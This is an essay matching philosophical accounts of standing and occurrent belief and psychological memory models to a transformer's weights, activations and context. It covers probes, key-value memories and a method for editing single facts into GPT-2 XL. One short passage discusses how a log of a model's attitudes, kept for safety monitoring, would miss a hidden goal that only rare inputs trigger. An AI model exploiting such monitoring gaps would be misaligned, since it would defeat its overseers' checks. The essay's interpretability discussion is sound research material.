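# Standing and occurrent belief as a model for weights and context in language models

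## Standing belief, working memory and the parts of a language model

In the philosophy of mind, a standing belief is one that a person has whether or not they are thinking of it. A person has an occurrent belief, or makes a judgment, when they take something to be true in active thought at a particular moment. Psychologists make a related distinction between long-term memory, the lasting store of facts, events and skills, and working memory, the small amount of information a person holds ready and manipulates during a task.

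A large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, also has lasting and passing parts. Training sets its weights, a huge collection of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh from the weights and the input text. Several authors have matched the human pairs to these parts, treating the weights as the lasting part and the activations or the input text as the passing part. How much this match explains depends on how both humans and models work, and the human side involves two separate distinctions.

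### A belief in and out of mind

A woman learns at school that kangaroos are marsupials, and the subject doesn't come up again for twenty years. Nobody would say that she stopped believing it during that time, even while she slept. Then her son points at a kangaroo in a zoo and asks what it is, and she thinks, and tells him, that it is a marsupial. Her standing belief has lasted twenty years by the time she makes this judgment, which takes a second or two.

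The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the contrast between standing and occurrent belief through ordinary dispositions. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, unlike "Corina is running a six-minute mile." The first sentence describes what she is prone to do, and it would be false if she would not do it under any conditions. Many authors therefore call standing belief "dispositional belief."

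What does the belief do for twenty years? Nothing anyone could observe, but it leaves the woman ready to answer a question, to infer that a young kangaroo grows up in a pouch, or to be astonished by a kangaroo egg. Standing beliefs also vary in how easily they come to mind, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and different prompts set them off differently. (She would presumably also agree at once that kangaroos do not own umbrellas, but a readiness to form a belief on first considering a question is different from having held it since school.)

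Some philosophers think that only the standing state should be called "belief". Tim Crane argues for this in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, using the case of sleep. On his view, to believe something is to take it to be the case, and beliefs can guide action only because they last. A creature that took things to be the case only as they appeared at the present moment would have to keep relearning every fact about its surroundings. An event in consciousness, by contrast, ends as soon as attention moves on. So what happened in the woman's mind at the zoo was not a belief, just as the breaking of a glass is not its fragility. Crane calls it a conscious thought or judgment. On this account, the word "occurrent" properly describes the episode of being conscious of a belief, rather than the belief itself.

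This looks like a dispute about a word, an objection Crane considers. He replies that the conscious episode ceases to exist when we fall asleep and the standing belief does not, so a shared name hides a difference in kind. He adds that nobody speaks of "occurrent knowledge", although knowledge guides behaviour in much the same way. The second point is rather weak, since it rests on English usage. The first is stronger, but it needs the premise that sleepers literally believe things, which Pitt (2016) denies in *Conscious Belief*. For Pitt, ascribing a belief to an unconscious woman is like saying that she sings well, which describes what happens when she sings. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* also rebuts Crane's arguments and sketches how belief states could be part of the stream of consciousness. There is also old precedent for calling the conscious episode "belief". As Crane and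 Farkas (2022) recount in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, David Hume used the word mainly in that sense and distinguished belief from imagining by how it feels.

One can distinguish the two without deciding which should be called "belief". The word "judgment" can mislead, because it suggests forming a new opinion, and Crane and Farkas warn that they also use it for bringing an old one to mind. Crane's earlier paper separates three cases. If the boy at the zoo considers what his mother tells him and accepts it, he is making up his mind. His mother's answer came to her without effort. If she had had to try to recall whether kangaroos were marsupials, she would have been working out what she already believed.

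The meaning of "occurrent" is just as unclear. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, finds that philosophers usually presuppose either that occurrent states are conscious states or that they are manifestations of dispositions. Bartlett thinks neither account is adequate and proposes that occurrent states are active states. The choice matters for a comparison with language models because engineers can measure activity inside a model, but there is no agreed way to measure consciousness there.

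A judgment also doesn't always reflect the standing state. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Gulf Between Occurrent Judgment and Dispositional Belief*, describes someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts in ways that seem inconsistent with it. He calls the person's belief "in-between", meaning that it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. Crane and Farkas suspect that such cases are often not best explained in terms of belief. A person may discriminate because of whose company they enjoy, much as visitors on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon show signs of terror while fully convinced that it is safe. On either account, one sincere answer is fallible evidence of how someone is disposed to act in the rest of their life.

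### What having a belief consists in

Philosophers also disagree about what the woman has had all these years. Representationalists hold that she has a representation, something in her head with the content that kangaroos are marsupials, and that it plays the right part in her reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Others think they are more like maps, partly because moving one mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, just as changing one belief often seems to change many others. Representationalists can give a simple mechanical account of the standing/occurrent distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the warehouse model. The representation is kept in storage. The belief becomes occurrent when the person retrieves the representation for use in reasoning, and stops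 being occurrent when they move to the next topic.

Dispositionalists care about the inner arrangement only to the extent that it affects what the woman is ready to do, think and feel. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though no one has looked inside his head.

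Both views have well-known problems. Early dispositionalists hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone, but a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas work. Defining one belief therefore involves other beliefs and desires. Later "liberal" dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, accept this and also count private reactions, such as feeling surprise or saying the thing silently to oneself. The problem for representationalists is that anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and it is hard to believe that each of these is stored separately. Representationalists usually reply that people store one such belief and can quickly derive the rest.

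Dispositionalism and representationalism are closer than their names suggest. Crane and Farkas observe that arguably every theory of standing belief requires the right dispositions, and that representationalists add a requirement about the mechanism that produces them. A dispositionalist can therefore study how a system behaves across many situations, while a representationalist must also examine its internal mechanism.

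### Long-term memory and working memory

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief is occurrent when something activates its contents, for instance by bringing them into working memory, and standing while those contents remain in storage. Whether this link between philosophy and psychology works depends on what working memory is, and psychologists have more than one model of it.

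They agree more about long-term memory. Cowan, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *The Relation Between Attention and Memory*, define it as the brain's store of a lifetime of learning and divide it into episodic, semantic and procedural types. The woman's memory of the school lesson would be episodic. Her knowledge of the fact about kangaroos would be semantic, and she can keep it even if she forgets the lesson entirely. Her ability to tie a shoelace would be procedural.

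Without rehearsal, the contents of short-term memory last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, which also traces how estimates of its capacity fell from about seven chunks to about four. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as a unit. For example, "FBI" is one chunk to most Americans but three separate letters to someone who doesn't know the abbreviation.

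Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model of working memory in 1974, after asking what short-term memory is for. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, describe how Baddeley and Hitch filled healthy adults' short-term memory with irrelevant material and then had them reason, understand prose or learn lists of words. A full load impaired performance moderately, and a load well below the limit had little or no effect. A full load should have severely impaired all three tasks if short-term memory were the whole workspace of thought, so Baddeley and Hitch inferred that the workspace has another component. They named it the central executive, a limited capacity for controlling attention. Their model also includes the phonological loop, which holds speech sounds that a person can refresh by silent repetition, and the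 visuospatial sketchpad, which holds shapes and locations.

Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, a limited store that combines material of different kinds, because people can repeat back a meaningful sentence much longer than the loop alone could hold. Hitch and colleagues now equate this buffer with the current focus of attention. They acknowledge that the executive remains the model's main weakness. Critics have long called it a homunculus, a little person in the head who does the difficult part.

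In Nelson Cowan's embedded-processes model, working memory includes the part of long-term memory that is currently more accessible than usual and, within that part, a focus of attention that holds about three to five unconnected chunks. The model has no separate buffers for sound and sight. Outside the focus of attention, activation fades (generally in under a minute for poorly learned items) and similar items interfere with each other. Cowan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw a word or a non-word every two seconds and had to decide which it was. People answered faster when an item was repeated, and this advantage shrank over the first several intervening items. Something about the earlier item evidently stayed active for a while after people had turned to the next one.

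When the woman at the zoo sees the animal, much of what she knows about Australia, hopping and pouches becomes more active, and "marsupial" enters the focus of attention. This is the closest match in psychology to the standing/occurrent distinction, because the same stored item is dormant at one time and active at another. But Cowan distinguishes three states (dormant, active, and active in the focus of attention), while the philosophers distinguish two. If "occurrent" means conscious, judgments most naturally belong in the focus, but if Bartlett is right that it means active, some of the material around the focus may also count as occurrent.

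Cowan's model also has critics. Hitch and colleagues point to patients with impaired short-term memory but intact long-term memory, which is hard to explain if short-term memory is just the active part of long-term memory. They also argue that activation can't account for memory of new sequences. Someone who hears a new telephone number already knows the digits but not their order, so there is no stored sequence to activate. Cowan accepts that the model needs a mechanism for encoding new associations, and suggests that this mechanism belongs to learning and memory in general. Norris (2019), in *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store*, calls this relabelling and argues that a fully specified version of the model would almost inevitably contain a recognisable short-term store. The critics seem right that activating old knowledge is not enough. It is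 harder to say whether the additional mechanism counts as a separate store, and the answer may partly depend on how one divides the system into parts.

Under any of these models, psychologists' distinction between long-term and working memory is between stores, whereas philosophers' distinction between standing and occurrent belief is between attitudes towards a claim. The two distinctions do not correspond. Long-term memory includes knowing how to ride a bicycle, and the Stanford encyclopedia says it is hard to see how such a skill could be a belief, unless cyclists have many beliefs about minute details of balance. Working memory can hold a tune, or the idea that kangaroos lay eggs, entertained for the sake of a joke. So the presence of content in a store, or its activity at a given moment, is not enough to show that anyone believes it.

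### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, programs that pass their input through a stack of similar layers in order. Suppose the input is "Kangaroos are a kind of".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, suppose each word here is a single token, which gives five. For each token, the program looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table that is part of the weights. The model also takes account of the order of the tokens. These vectors are the first activations, and at this stage the vector for "of" would be the same whatever the sentence was about.

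Each layer then does two things. First, its attention block moves information between tokens. It uses each token's vector to compute three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query for "of" with the keys for "of" and all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the larger the share of that token's value that goes into the updated vector for "of". Tokens never draw on later ones. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel. Attention can therefore carry information computed at "Kangaroos" to the end of the prompt.

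The layer's feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, and in its simplest form, it replaces the vector $x$ with

$$x + W_2\, f(W_1 x),$$

where $f$ is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights, and they are the same for every prompt. The vector $x$ and everything the block computes from it are activations, and they depend on what came in.

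After the last layer, the model converts the final vector for "of" into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 5 for "marsupial", 3 for "mammal" and 1 for "bird", their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

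To avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for each new token, the program saves the keys and values of the earlier tokens, at every layer, in the key-value cache. When "marsupial" goes through the layers, the attention blocks read those keys and values from the cache.

### What lasts, and for how long

The context is the sequence of tokens that the model has received or written so far in a session. The context and the other parts last for very different lengths of time.

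| Part | At the next token | When the session ends | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations outside the cache | Gone; the new token has its own | Gone | Gone |
| Key-value cache | Stays and grows | Normally goes | Out of date, because new weights give new keys and values |
| Context | Stays and grows | Goes, unless other software saves it | A saved copy is still readable |
| Weights | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

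The cache is less independent than it looks in the table. If the program deletes the cache but keeps the text, it can recover the same numbers, apart from rounding, by running the same tokens through the same weights. The context is therefore the real record of the session, and the cache only saves time.

Training works more slowly, adjusting the weights in many small steps so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in its training text. Later stages adjust the weights further towards answers the developers want. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, calls language models "natively stateless", meaning that each run is independent and nothing carries over between sessions automatically. A chatbot that appears to remember last week's conversation usually relies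 on separate software, which keeps notes outside the model and puts them into the new context as text.

Researchers can study activations while they exist by using probes and activation interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, such as whether a sentence in the prompt is true. In an activation intervention, researchers alter some activations partway through a run and see how the output changes.

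## The proposed match between kinds of belief and parts of a model

Philosophers have mostly matched standing belief to a model's weights and occurrent belief to its activations. Engineers who write about memory have mostly matched long-term memory to the weights and working memory to the context. These proposals are easy to confuse because both give the weights the same role. But the context is text, and activations are numbers the model computes from it.

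### Weights and activations

In two short parenthetical remarks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional attitudes, his term for standing ones, in its weights. This commits him to little about minds, because he works with "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat plausibly has when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70.

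Chalmers wants the distinction for a research programme that explains AI systems by what they take to be true and what they aim at. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A researcher also needs to know whether a proposition is a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

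A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably has infinitely many dispositional beliefs. Anyone who believes that kangaroos are marsupials would also believe that kangaroos are marsupials or the moon is cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, logging only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or searching for all attitudes that meet a criterion.

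Restricting the list to occurrent attitudes is a sensible engineering choice. The list of standing beliefs is infinite partly because it counts dispositions to believe as beliefs. Removing those dispositions would require distinguishing what the weights hold from what the model would work out when asked, and the model's answers alone don't show the difference. It is also impossible to ask the model everything, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different prompts of only ten tokens.

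But one reason to log a system's attitudes is safety, and the log wouldn't include a goal that only rare inputs activate until such an input arrived. Similarly, a log of the woman's judgments between school and the zoo wouldn't include anything about kangaroos. A search might find the goal, but current methods mostly involve giving the model inputs and examining its activations or output. That produces more occurrent states, and someone still has to infer the standing goal from them.

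In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein make the same match in a footnote that was already in their 2024 preprint, though they write of dispositional and occurrent "representations", a more cautious word than "beliefs". They are answering an argument, drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton, that a model has no beliefs because beliefs must be open to revision and its weights no longer change. They reply that the occurrent representations change as the prompt supplies evidence. A model could therefore have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones, and its weights would hold fixed representations that guide inference but aren't beliefs.

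This reply depends on what "occurrent" means. If an occurrent belief is an episode of being conscious of a lasting belief, as Crane holds, nothing can have occurrent beliefs without also having lasting ones. If "occurrent" means active, as Bartlett proposes, a model can perhaps have only occurrent beliefs.

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples suggests what such a state might look like. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The weights hold whatever the model needs to work out the position in a new game from the moves, but not the position itself. "Marsupial" presumably comes from the weights much more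 directly. In a person, this would be the difference between working something out and recalling it, and the word "occurrent" covers both. Most of the evidence in the paper concerns activations or behaviour, so the proposed match between standing belief and weights has much less support.

The match is older than language models. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, drew a similar line for networks of simple units with weighted connections, which they took to be an idealised description of the brain's own networks. Given an input, such a network settles into a stable pattern of activation, which they count as an explicit but transient representation. The connection weights are the network's long-term memory. What they hold is "potentially explicit", because the right cue will make the network produce the corresponding pattern. But the weights also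 determine how the network processes every input, so their content is "tacit" too, like the know-how built into a machine's basic operations. O'Brien and Opie conclude that in these networks the two labels come to the same thing. (More recently, Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, has argued that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.)

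Their account adds a point missing from Chalmers's brief statement, which is that the weights are never idle. Information that a conventional computer could derive but hasn't yet derived has no effect on what it does, whereas all the information in a network's weights contributes to its response to every input. A simple transformer is similar, since it processes "Kangaroos are a kind of" and "The capital of France is" with the same matrices. So if a model's standing belief about Paris is dormant during the kangaroo prompt, what is dormant must be something like the effect the weights would have on a different input, not the weights themselves. Storage also overlaps, because every connection weight contributes to every pattern the network can produce. Ramsey, Stich and Garon used this feature to argue that such networks contain no separate beliefs.

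O'Brien and Opie used the distinction to build a theory of consciousness, in which experience is identical to the brain's stable activation patterns and the weights account for unconscious processing. The psychologist Max Velmans objects with the case of a diner who gets the bill before the menu. The diner knows immediately that something is wrong, without consciously going over how restaurants work, so Velmans argues that the unconscious knowledge must be "explicit" enough to have that effect. But he uses "explicit" to mean well formed in meaning, while O'Brien and Opie use it to mean that a distinct physical object carries each item of knowledge. Knowledge in the weights could therefore be explicit in his sense but not in theirs.

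The theory would need changes before anyone could apply it to a transformer, because a transformer computes each layer's activations once for each token and does not settle into a stable pattern. O'Brien and Opie also hold that one activation pattern never represents more than one thing, but Chalmers describes a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers broke activations down into features from a list of 34 million, with about 100 active at a time.

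### Weights and context

Liang and colleagues give the usual engineering version. They match what the weights hold, which they call parametric memory, to human long-term memory. They match the context window, the text the model can process at one time, to working memory, which the key-value cache implements. They add external memory, such as a database from which software fetches passages into the context. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has popularised a similar comparison between weights and context.

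The survey is for people who build agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks and must keep track of them, so it describes the weaknesses of each store. The weights contain nothing from after the end of training. They encode facts as probabilities rather than exact records, so the model may make things up where its evidence is thin. Retraining is expensive and can destroy older knowledge. The context is easy to change, and some windows now hold millions of tokens, but long contexts take a lot of computation to process. Models also tend to neglect the middle of the window in favour of the beginning and end, which the survey likens to a bias in human memory. Liang and colleagues conclude that the window suits immediate instructions better than lasting knowledge.

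An engineer could discover all these limits without having heard of working memory. The psychological terms are mainly useful for sorting the options, and they only need to fit loosely to do that.

A loose fit also leaves room for surveys to disagree. Shan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models*, match the prompt to sensory memory, the context window to short-term memory, and external databases to long-term memory. The first of these seems wrong. By their own account, a visual impression lasts between a quarter of a second and two seconds, but a prompt normally stays in the context with everything else. Their placing of long-term memory is more reasonable. Human long-term memory both keeps old knowledge and takes in new experience. In a deployed model the weights do the former and an external store can do the latter, so either could claim the name. (Even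 Shan and colleagues say elsewhere that AI systems use semantic memory for facts from their training material, which would put part of long-term memory back in the weights.)

### Where the two pairings disagree

Suppose a model has just processed "Kangaroos are a kind of" and has not yet written the next token. Its final activations favour "marsupial". If occurrent belief belongs in the activations, the model has, or nearly has, the occurrent belief that kangaroos are marsupials. But if working memory is the context, that fact has not entered working memory, because the word "marsupial" isn't in the context yet.

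Suppose the context contains a 200-page contract and the user asks for a joke about penguins. If the whole context is in working memory, so is clause 41 of the contract. It is much less clear that the model has any occurrent belief about that clause. The key-value cache complicates the case because it includes activations saved from clause 41. Whether these give the model an occurrent belief depends on whether a saved activation counts as active while the model makes almost no use of it.

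Text and activations can also contribute differently to a single answer. A coin that lands heads in 6 of 8 tosses has the same observed rate, 75%, as one that lands heads in 48 of 64. But eight more tosses, all tails, would lower the first rate to 37.5% and the second only to 66.7%. To respond sensibly to new tosses, one needs to know how many tosses the 75% is based on.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests nine open-weight models on this kind of difference. The models reach the same prediction by different routes, such as seeing outcomes, reading a summary or having their activations altered, and then receive new evidence. The study finds that they hold an answer without the evidence behind it. They recover the strength of that evidence each time from the text they re-read, but not very accurately. For models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted for as much as a few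 dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest.

This is a difficulty for a thought log that contains only occurrent attitudes. Two entries could give a claim the same credence, yet the model could respond quite differently to the next piece of evidence because the contexts differ. Chalmers's proposed extension, "reason logging", would link each attitude to the earlier ones that support it, which might help if it also covered the text in the context.

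If the human side of each comparison carried over to models, one would expect the following:

| | Standing and occurrent belief as weights and activations | Long-term and working memory as weights and context |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Beliefs in the weights outlast every use; judgments in the activations end when processing moves on | Knowledge in the weights lasts; items in the context fade within seconds without rehearsal |
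| Separateness of items | One belief can become active without the rest | The context holds distinct chunks, and similar ones interfere with each other |
| Capacity | Vast in the weights; a few judgments at a time in the activations | Vast in the weights; about three to five unconnected chunks in the context |
| Route to activity | An input triggers a stored belief, which then shows in the activations | Recall brings a stored fact into the context, so the model has to write it down |
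| Revisability | A change of mind in the activations also changes the standing belief in the weights | Some of what is in the context gradually passes into the weights |

No experiment is needed to show that both predictions about revision fail, because normal use doesn't change the weights. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the match. Goldstein and Levinstein need the weights to stay fixed while the activations respond to evidence, because that is how a model could have only occurrent beliefs. For someone building an agent, fixed weights are a defect to repair with an external store. They matter less for a thought log, although a reader could learn nothing about the model's next session from an entry recording a change of mind.

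Text in the context doesn't fade as items in human working memory do. As long as the first token stays in the window, it is as exact after 100,000 more tokens as it was at the start. A window of a million tokens is also far larger than the three to five chunks that working memory holds. A defender of the comparison could reply that capacity should mean how much of the text a model can use at once, which may be far less than the window holds.

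A model that answers "marsupial" straight away has used the fact before any text states it, as the belief pairing predicts. But many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. A fact recalled in one of those steps enters the context, where the model can then read it as text.

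## Whether weights store beliefs as separate items

A woman who forgets that kangaroos are marsupials can go on believing that dogs have fur. In everyday talk, people gain and lose beliefs one at a time, and a single belief can cause what someone says or does. If a model's weights hold standing beliefs of this kind, it should be possible to remove one without changing the others.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use "propositional modularity" for the everyday view that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each able to cause behaviour on its own. In their example of separateness, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In their example of causation, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau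 believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. On the everyday view, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, a memory that they thought contained no separate beliefs. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input encodes a proposition, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the predicate, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and below 0.1 for each of six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". The network also generalised a little. Its output was high for "Cats have legs" and low for "Cats have scales", two propositions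 outside its training set.

Network A stores all its knowledge in 68 connection weights and five biases (constants that the units add to their inputs). Every proposition goes through the same four hidden units, so the weights that help produce the answer about dogs and fur also help produce the answer about fish and gills. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network stands for any one proposition. They also think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about fish played a role when the network evaluated the claim about dogs.

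Network B had the same training as Network A, plus a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model with a labelled node for each proposition, adding that proposition would have meant adding one node. Networks A and B differ in many places throughout, and none of these differences is the belief that fish have eggs. The two networks also share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that a scientist could identify as the belief that dogs have fur.

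The argument was that if networks like these turned out to be the best account of human memory, we would have to conclude that beliefs don't exist, just as chemists concluded about phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. The conclusion is less dramatic for a language model, but the reasoning applies to any network that stores information in the same overlapping way.

### Patterns, dispositions and a concession

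Some critics suggested that a network's beliefs might be its patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take a particular set of values, and each proposition produces a different set. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a belief such as that kangaroos are marsupials lasts for years between uses, while the pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition. A network also has at most one pattern at a time, whereas a person has a great many beliefs at once. These objections seem decisive against locating standing beliefs in the activations.

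Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern whenever it receives the proposition as input, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even while dry. Some added that connectionists could then treat dispositional beliefs as dispositions to produce patterns, and occurrent beliefs as the patterns themselves. Chalmers now proposes nearly the same correspondence for language models.

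Ramsey and colleagues agree that these dispositions last, but object that they are the wrong sort of lasting state. Suppose that Clouseau's memory is a network like A, and that the butler's story makes it produce the pattern for "The butler is lying". The network is also disposed to produce other patterns in response to questions about the hotel and the train. On the common-sense view, Clouseau's belief about the train might have led him to conclude that the butler is lying while his belief about the hotel did nothing, or the reverse on another occasion. He might even have drawn the conclusion some time ago and now just be reporting it. Ramsey and colleagues can find no way to state these differences in terms of the network's dispositions. The disposition behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another, so none can be active while the rest are idle.

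According to this reply, something in the weights lasts, but not as separate items. Separate items could, however, be there but hard to find. A word processor may scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, and a person looking at the memory would struggle to say where the sentence was. Someone who knew enough about the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Critics suggested that networks might store propositions in a similarly hidden way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out, and that if anyone discovered such a code their argument would be "seriously undermined". They thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely.

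### Feed-forward layers as memories

The obvious place to look for such a code in a transformer is the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a typical model's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, propose a way to read them. Let $k_i$ be the $i$-th row of the block's first matrix $W_1$, and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of its second matrix $W_2$. What the block adds to a token's vector $x$ is then

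$$W_2 f(W_1 x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Each pair of $k_i$ and $v_i$ is one "memory". The key $k_i$ measures how well the current activations fit some pattern, and the better they fit, the more of the value $v_i$ the block adds. (These keys and values are weights. The keys and values in attention are activations, and have nothing to do with them.)

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer, each made up of a key and a value. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. In the upper layers, some values also predicted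 the next word of the passage that most strongly activated their key. The value's top-ranked word matched that next word up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for a random guess.

If such a memory's key does not fit the input, the memory contributes exactly nothing, so there is a definite answer to whether it played a part on a given occasion. Ramsey and colleagues could not find such an answer for Network A. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories.

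These memories are not beliefs, though, since "ends with 'substitutes'" is not something anyone could believe. Hundreds of memories also act together, and in at least 68% of cases the word a layer ranked highest was not the top word of any single memory. In many of the remaining cases it was a word like "the" or "of". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds these memories almost as interpretable as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network to break activations down into parts. The memories can therefore help researchers identify which concepts are active but, as with Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans*, active concepts do not reveal which proposition they make up.

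### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole facts and tried to change them one at a time. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is small by current standards.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" locates a fact by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and all its activations are saved. The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third adds the same noise but restores one of the saved activations, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at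 the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks.

They then treated the second matrix of one such block, $W$, as a memory that turns a key for a subject into a value containing facts about it. Here a key is a whole pattern of activation, whereas Geva and colleagues had one key for each unit. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

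1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on a number of short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the activations that go into $W$ at the last token.
2. Find the value $v_*$. Search for an output of the block that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing.
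3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to everything else in the memory.

The third step has an exact solution. If $C$ is a matrix that records how keys vary together in ordinary text, the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying this by the key $k$ of some other subject shows how far the edit spills over. The output for $k$ changes by

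$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle itself, so the whole change takes effect. It is 0 for a subject whose key has no overlap with $k_*$, as measured using $C$, so none of the change takes effect. A subject with a fraction of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that this kind of case would cause them trouble. The edit normally alters every number in $W$, so the new fact has no separate location in the matrix. Yet the edit mostly affects one subject, much as deleting a sentence from a word processor removes only that sentence, even if it was stored in scattered pieces. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, had already pointed to a very simple network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one could add or delete a single distributed representation.

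Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 such edits, each replacing a true fact with a false one. They checked paraphrases of the prompt and neighbouring subjects for which the old answer was still right, such as other things in Seattle when the edit was about the Space Needle.

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer to the original prompt | Prefers it for paraphrases | Still prefers the old answer for neighbours |
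|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary further training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After the edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Further training of one layer moved much of Seattle to Paris along with the Space Needle. The edit hardly did so.

### What else an edit changes

A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would stop expecting to find it in Seattle, whichever way round someone put the question. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in one direction only. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need one edit each. (This is related to a failure of recall known as the reversal curse.)

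In other respects an edit spreads too far. After Meng and colleagues inserted the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, neither of which follows from a career in medicine. Meng and colleagues describe such additions as plausible guesses with no basis in evidence. Volunteers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than that of a model retrained under tighter limits.

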